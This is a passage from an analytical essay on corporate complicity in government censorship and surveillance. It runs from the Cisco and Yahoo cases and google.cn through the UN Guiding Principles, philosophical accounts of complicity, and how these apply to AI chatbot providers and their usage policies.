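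Cisco won because the plaintiffs had no right to bring the claim in an American court. None of the justices decided whether Cisco had done what the plaintiffs alleged, so the ruling does not clear the company of complicity. At this stage, Cisco did not dispute that international law recognises liability for aiding such abuses.

The families of Shi Tao and Wang Xiaoning had used the same two statutes against Yahoo. A similar suit today would almost certainly fail at the start. As the majority acknowledged, few plaintiffs had won a final judgment under the Alien Tort Statute, but many more had obtained large settlements. Yahoo paid the families through a settlement, and future victims have lost most of the bargaining power that produced it. Three weeks after the ruling, CACI (2026), a military contractor, cited it in its defence in another suit under the statute. The Supreme Court has since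 issued its formal judgment, returning the Cisco case to the appeals court.

David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues who had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, criticised the decision in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026). The title slightly overstates the ruling's effect, since Congress could still create a right to sue and the ruling does not bind courts in other countries. But until Congress or a foreign court acts, foreign victims have far less legal leverage over American companies than Yahoo's users had in 2007.

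The ruling changes less for companies that only censor than for companies that help a state find people. The plaintiffs accused Cisco of aiding seven kinds of violation, including torture, forced labour and prolonged arbitrary detention, but not the suppression of information. Someone who got censored search results on google.cn would have had a weak case even before 2026.

### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

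The Guiding Principles do not depend on anyone's right to sue. Under Principle 17, companies should look for the harm they may be involved in before it happens, a process called human rights due diligence. Principle 19 and its commentary then divide involvement into three kinds, each with its own response:

| Involvement | Meaning | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own conduct produces the harm | Stop or prevent it |
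| Contributing | The company adds to a harm that others also bring about | Stop its contribution, and use its influence to reduce the harm that remains |
| Directly linked | A business partner causes the harm, which is connected to the company's products or services, but the company has not contributed | Use its influence, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship |

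A company that causes or contributes to a harm should help remedy it. Before ending a relationship with a partner, the company should consider how severe the abuse is, how much it depends on the partner, and whether leaving would itself damage people's rights.

Yahoo contributed to Shi's imprisonment by supplying the account records. A chatbot provider would contribute to censorship if it hid reports about Egyptian prisons because an official told it to. If a ministry bought ordinary access to the same model and used it to draft orders against journalists without the provider's help, the provider would at most be directly linked to the harm. If the provider learned of this and kept supplying the ministry, there would be a stronger case that it was contributing.

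Some refusals involve no complicity. If a model refuses to write the Saudi flyer for a user in Sydney, and no official asked for the refusal, the provider alone has caused the loss. It may deserve criticism for training the model badly, but it has not assisted another wrongdoer.

Complicity can also have a looser meaning. According to the commentary on Principle 17, people may see a company as complicit when it benefits from someone else's abuse. Wettstein's *The Duty to Protect* examines "silent complicity", which depends on a company's moral stature rather than on any particular act. Critics might make this charge against a company that sold a harmless permit checker to a censoring government and never mentioned the censorship. This criticism is real, but much weaker than saying that the company did the censoring.

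### Lepora and Goodin's factors

Principle 19 sorts companies into categories, but two contributors can deserve very different amounts of blame. *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) offers a way to compare them that draws on philosophy, law and experience of emergency medicine in conflicts. Lepora and Goodin set a low threshold for complicity. They argue that the contributor must voluntarily do something that contributes to another's wrong, knowing that the other's act is wrong and that their own act contributes to it, but need not share the wrongdoer's aim.

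Above the threshold, blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for helping, how large the contribution is, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Contributors are more responsible the more voluntarily and knowingly they act. Reagle's summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, lists several factors that determine the size of the contribution, including whether the act was essential, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the contributor helped to plan the wrong. In their own summary of the book, Goodin and Lepora also mention how frequent the contribution is, which matters for software that repeats it automatically.

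Lepora and Goodin define how essential an act is with a ratio they call centrality. List the ways in which the wrong could happen and weight each by its probability. Then:

centrality = total probability of the ways in which the act is necessary ÷ total probability of all the ways

Two examples with invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the Chinese police had a 0.7 probability of identifying Shi through Yahoo's records and a 0.3 probability of identifying him through an informer. The centrality of Yahoo's disclosure is then 0.7. In the second example, 100 people in China fail to reach a banned page. The national firewall would have blocked 95 of them anyway. The other five have software to get past the firewall and fail only because google.cn hid the link, so Google's centrality is 0.05.

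The table compares Yahoo and google.cn with a hypothetical chatbot whose provider has tuned it to present a government's political line as its own view. Semafor's source said the UAE hoped for something similar from the G42 project, but no published evidence shows that OpenAI agreed.

| Factor | Yahoo's disclosure | google.cn | Tuned chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | A journalist got ten years in prison | Many people lost political information | Many people may adopt official claims without knowing where they came from |
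| Voluntariness | Staff risked prosecution, but Yahoo had chosen to keep data within reach | Google chose to accept the licence terms | High, if the provider could have declined the contract |
| Knowledge | The demand mentioned state secrets, though executives said they did not know the nature of the case | Full | Full, because the provider trains the slant |
| Essential? | Probably | Mostly not | Not for spreading the claims, but yes for lending them the provider's credibility |
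| Reversible? | Not the years in prison | The links were, but missed information may have mattered at the time | The model is, but users' beliefs may not be |
| Shared purpose | No sign of it | No sign of it | Partly, because the provider must aim for the slant in order to deliver it |

Yahoo's disclosure rates worse than google.cn, mainly because the harm to Shi was serious and irreversible. Google scores badly on one of the smaller factors, though, because it compiled its own blacklist and so helped plan the censorship as well as carry it out.

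The tuned chatbot is harder to classify. Its makers might not care whether anyone admires the ruling family, but they would have promised to build a chatbot that favors it, so balanced answers would mean they had failed. Google, by contrast, could have dropped every filter on google.cn and still had the product it wanted.

### Withholding, asserting and identifying

In these cases, a provider can withhold an answer, assert something because a state wants it asserted, or help a state identify a speaker.

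When a provider withholds an answer, notifying the user that it has done so reduces part of the harm. A notice helps much less when the answer is false or slanted, because the user wanted the chatbot's judgment and received the government's instead. In that case, the notice helps only if the chatbot attributes the claim to the government rather than presenting it as true.

A provider that helps identify a speaker makes it easier for the police to find and arrest that person. It can do this by handing over prompts, as Yahoo handed over account records, or by supplying a model that works out who wrote an anonymous post. If the person is jailed, neither a notice nor a later correction can restore the freedom they lost.

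Identifying users is therefore usually the most serious, followed by asserting claims and then withholding information, but the facts can change this order. Hiding a report that a district is under attack could kill someone, which is worse than writing a mildly flattering paragraph about a minister that may do very little harm. Handing over the records of a user who is planning a bombing may be right. A provider should require stronger reasons before complying with the kinds of demands that are usually more serious.

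### Brenkert and Monge on google.cn

The philosophical literature on Google in China mostly concerns the mildest of these acts. In *Google, Human Rights, and Moral Compromise*, Brenkert starts from the idea that freedom of information is a right not to have others block information one could otherwise obtain. A newspaper that declines to print a story does not violate this right, and neither does a search engine that lists only evangelical websites, as long as people can use other search engines. So if Google had filtered results on its own initiative in an open market, it would not have violated anyone's right to information.

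China was different because the state required every search engine to filter, so people had no unfiltered one to use instead. Brenkert argues that Google became guilty of "obedient complicity" by joining that system, because it followed rules that supported the state's deliberate and significant violation of human rights. He compares Google to a company that followed the rules of apartheid in South Africa.

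A 2004 UN document offered companies a way to avoid this conclusion by counting assistance as complicity only if the abuse would probably not have occurred to the same extent, or in the same way, without it. Brenkert thinks Google would not have counted as complicit under that test, but was complicit anyway. Lepora and Goodin's approach handles this better than a simple yes or no, because low centrality reduces Google's blame without removing it.

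Brenkert nevertheless concludes that Google was permitted to filter, as a moral compromise that left it guilty of a wrong. He judges such compromises by four tests:

- **Fairness:** whether the company takes advantage of rivals that respect the right, and whether respecting it would demand too much of the company. All Google's competitors were filtering.
- **Harm:** how serious the violation is and whether the company adds to it. Brenkert compares google.cn to one more screen in front of a view that other screens already block.
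- **Integrity:** whether the company acts openly and protects its central values overall.
- **Mitigation:** whether it reduces the damage. Google gave notice and kept email and blogs off Chinese servers. Brenkert thought it could also publish the filtered terms and tell users how to get around the filter.

The fairness test has held up poorly. Before Google left China, Brenkert assumed that staying out would significantly harm the company, but Google stopped filtering in 2010 and remained one of the most successful companies in the world. The harm test also fits a chatbot poorly. A slanted answer blocks nothing, since users can still read everything they could read before. If the right to information is only a right not to be blocked, such an answer would not violate it, which suggests that this view is too narrow for a product that states conclusions.

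Monge (2014), in *Institutionally Driven Moral Conflicts and Managerial Action*, argues that Google's managers were not bound to do wrong whichever way they chose. In Monge's view, contributing to another's wrong can be permissible if managers meet at least two conditions. They must intend to minimize the company's complicity and act accordingly, which will usually include trying to change the system. They must also tell the people affected that they take the interests at stake seriously.

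Google met the second condition reasonably well and made some progress on the first by helping to found the Global Network Initiative. The tuned chatbot would fail the first condition outright, because a manager cannot minimize a slant while selling it. For filtering, Monge and Brenkert would recommend much the same conduct, but they disagree about whether a manager who follows the recommendation should still feel guilty.

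*Google in China*, an analysis based on natural law and human rights, rejects any compromise and concludes that a responsible company must not help a repressive state carry out censorship. It also recommends self-regulation over new laws, which it predicts would be ineffective. That is optimistic, given how companies regulated themselves before they faced outside scrutiny.

### "Partial access is better than none"

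Google's main defence in 2006 has three premises:

1. If the company refuses to censor, the state will block or cripple its service.
2. A censored service gives users more than they would have without it.
3. That gain outweighs the wrong of censoring.

The first premise is often true. The second was plausible for google.cn but is much weaker for Bing, which Citizen Lab found to be more restrictive than Baidu on political subjects. Brenkert's best objection is to the third. Google treated all information as equivalent, but more pages about picnics on Tiananmen Square do not make up for hiding the massacre there. An opinion article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre rejected the defence altogether.

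A defender can reply that some of the extra pages were about AIDS and avian flu, and that a sick person who finds treatment has gained something important. Refusing to serve that person would not have given anyone information about the massacre either. This is a good reply for a search engine that withholds results and admits it, but it doesn't defend the other two acts. A user who gets a false answer has not received part of the truth, and better medical information for the public does not help a person whose records the company gave to the police.

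### "A more compliant rival would take the market"

This defence is that a rival would replace the company and behave at least as badly, and that a company does no wrong by doing what would have happened anyway.

Baidu was certainly ready to replace Google. In 2006 Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom* found that Yahoo censored its Chinese search engine about as much as Baidu did, and far more than Google and Microsoft did. Google could therefore argue, as Yahoo could not, that its departure would leave users with something worse.

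The last premise is the weakest, because every company in the market could use it. If Yahoo and Baidu are each innocent because the other would have done the same, then people have lost their rights and nobody has done anything wrong. The defender's best response is to give up the claim of innocence and argue only that the company did less damage than its replacement would have. That can be a good reason to stay, but the company then has to keep measuring how much less damage it does. With AI, a government could also tune a downloadable model to give slanted answers without a large provider's help, though the model would then lack the provider's reputation.

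### "Companies should obey local law"

The argument for complying is that states have the right to make laws for their own territory, that foreign companies should obey those laws, and that a company that only obeys is not to blame for what the laws contain. The last step fails in the apartheid example, because a legal duty explains why a company acted but does not settle whether the law was just. Palfrey and Zittrain, in *Catalysts for corporate responsibility in cyberspace*, give a more careful version, in which the choice is fairly easy if the censorship is entirely legitimate under international law and norms.

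Defenders of sovereignty have a point. Nobody in Egypt elected the managers of an American AI company, and there is something wrong with letting them decide which Egyptian laws to obey. A company can partly meet this objection by holding Egypt to the Covenant, which Egypt ratified. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have not ratified it, so there the company has to rely on the UN's standard for business, which their citizens did not choose either.

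However, sovereignty alone is not enough to defend compliance. A state's authority over its territory may let it block a chatbot, but it doesn't follow that a foreign company must enter the market and help censor. The company can stay out without breaking any local law. If it does enter, it can obey many laws while contesting the few that require a serious abuse, roughly as Principle 23 recommends.

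### "Democracies restrict speech too"

Germany had Twitter hide a neo-Nazi group's account, and France ordered Yahoo to block auctions of Nazi objects. A defender of complying with local speech laws might ask why companies may obey those orders but not one from Saudi Arabia.

The defence of companies that comply with authoritarian states' orders is that democracies also order companies to withhold speech, and companies are not complicit when they comply with those orders. This defence assumes that the two kinds of order do not differ in any relevant way, and the objection is that they do. A German court can explain its order in public under a law that people can vote to change, and the ban it enforces does not protect the government from criticism. The three-part test detects these differences.

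The defender's best reply is that democracies fail the test too. India holds elections, but X argues in court that officials there are using a legal power they do not have. A provider that obeyed every democracy and resisted every monarchy would be judging orders by the type of government that issued them. The reply is correct and improves the rule, but the defence still fails. Providers should judge each order on its merits, whichever state sends it. They could then refuse a German order to hide criticism of the chancellor and obey a Saudi order to remove stolen medical records.

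### "Staff and users must be protected"

Governments do threaten employees, and companies have a strong duty to keep them out of prison. But it is doubtful that complying is the only way to protect them. Monge objects that Google would have a duty to protect employees in China only if it chose to operate there, so that duty can't count as a reason for going in. A company should not be able to justify a decision by citing a danger to employees that the decision itself created.

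But the employee in Cairo did not decide to open the office, and deserves protection when the police arrive, however foolish that decision was. The danger therefore reduces the blame for complying today without making compliance right, and this excuse weakens if the company leaves its staff exposed for years. An employee who hands over a record under threat of arrest may deserve no blame, even though the company deserves blame for putting the record there.

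A provider can usually protect users without refusing to answer, by warning them or keeping fewer records. Slanted answers leave users worse informed and protect only the government, by shielding it from its critics.

### Bans on censorship by customers

AI providers also decide what their customers may do for governments. Anthropic's *Updating our usage policy* announced a ban on using the company's products to pick out content for a government to censor. The ban applies in every country where Anthropic permits their use. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quotes the clause, which forbids customers to "analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization". The clause appears beside limits on surveillance and policing that had reportedly frustrated American law enforcement agencies.

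Anthropic's *Usage Policy* provides for contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example of an exception but kept the ban on censorship even for those customers. OpenAI's red lines partly overlap with Anthropic's restrictions, but their ban on eroding civic participation is harder to enforce than a ban on a named activity such as censorship.

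Anthropic's clause clearly covers a ministry that pastes 10,000 posts into a chatbot and asks which ones insult the ruler. It less clearly covers a ministry that tells its own public chatbot never to discuss prisons, because nobody is sorting other people's posts, though residents might lose just as much information.

The clause is also hard to reconcile with what a provider may have to do itself. If the Saudi regulator ordered Anthropic to keep a human rights group's website out of Claude's search results and Anthropic complied, it would be withholding specific content at a government's demand, and it would probably use software to find that content. A customer who did this work for the regulator would break the policy. Nothing published shows that Anthropic has received such an order.

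Anthropic could defend refusing to help a customer censor speech for a government while obeying an order about its own product. The customer would be volunteering a tool for use on everyone's speech, whereas Anthropic would be under legal pressure. That distinction is fair, but a social network that used Claude to carry out a Saudi order against 183 accounts would be under pressure too, and it is debatable whether the network would be acting "on behalf of" the government. If Anthropic refused the network but complied with its own order, users in Riyadh could reasonably ask why the source of the pressure mattered more than its effect on them.

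Read literally, the clause could even stop a customer from helping the police find child abuse images for removal, which Anthropic surely does not intend. Anthropic would be more consistent if it defined censorship as restriction that fails the three-part test and applied that definition to both its customers and itself. The definition would allow both to remove the images but not to search for insults to a ruler. A provider that still felt compelled to obey an unjustified order would at least have to call its own conduct censorship.

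A ban that applies to customers also doesn't prevent refusals that no government requested. Even if every customer obeyed the policy, Claude could still refuse to write the flyer about the crown prince.
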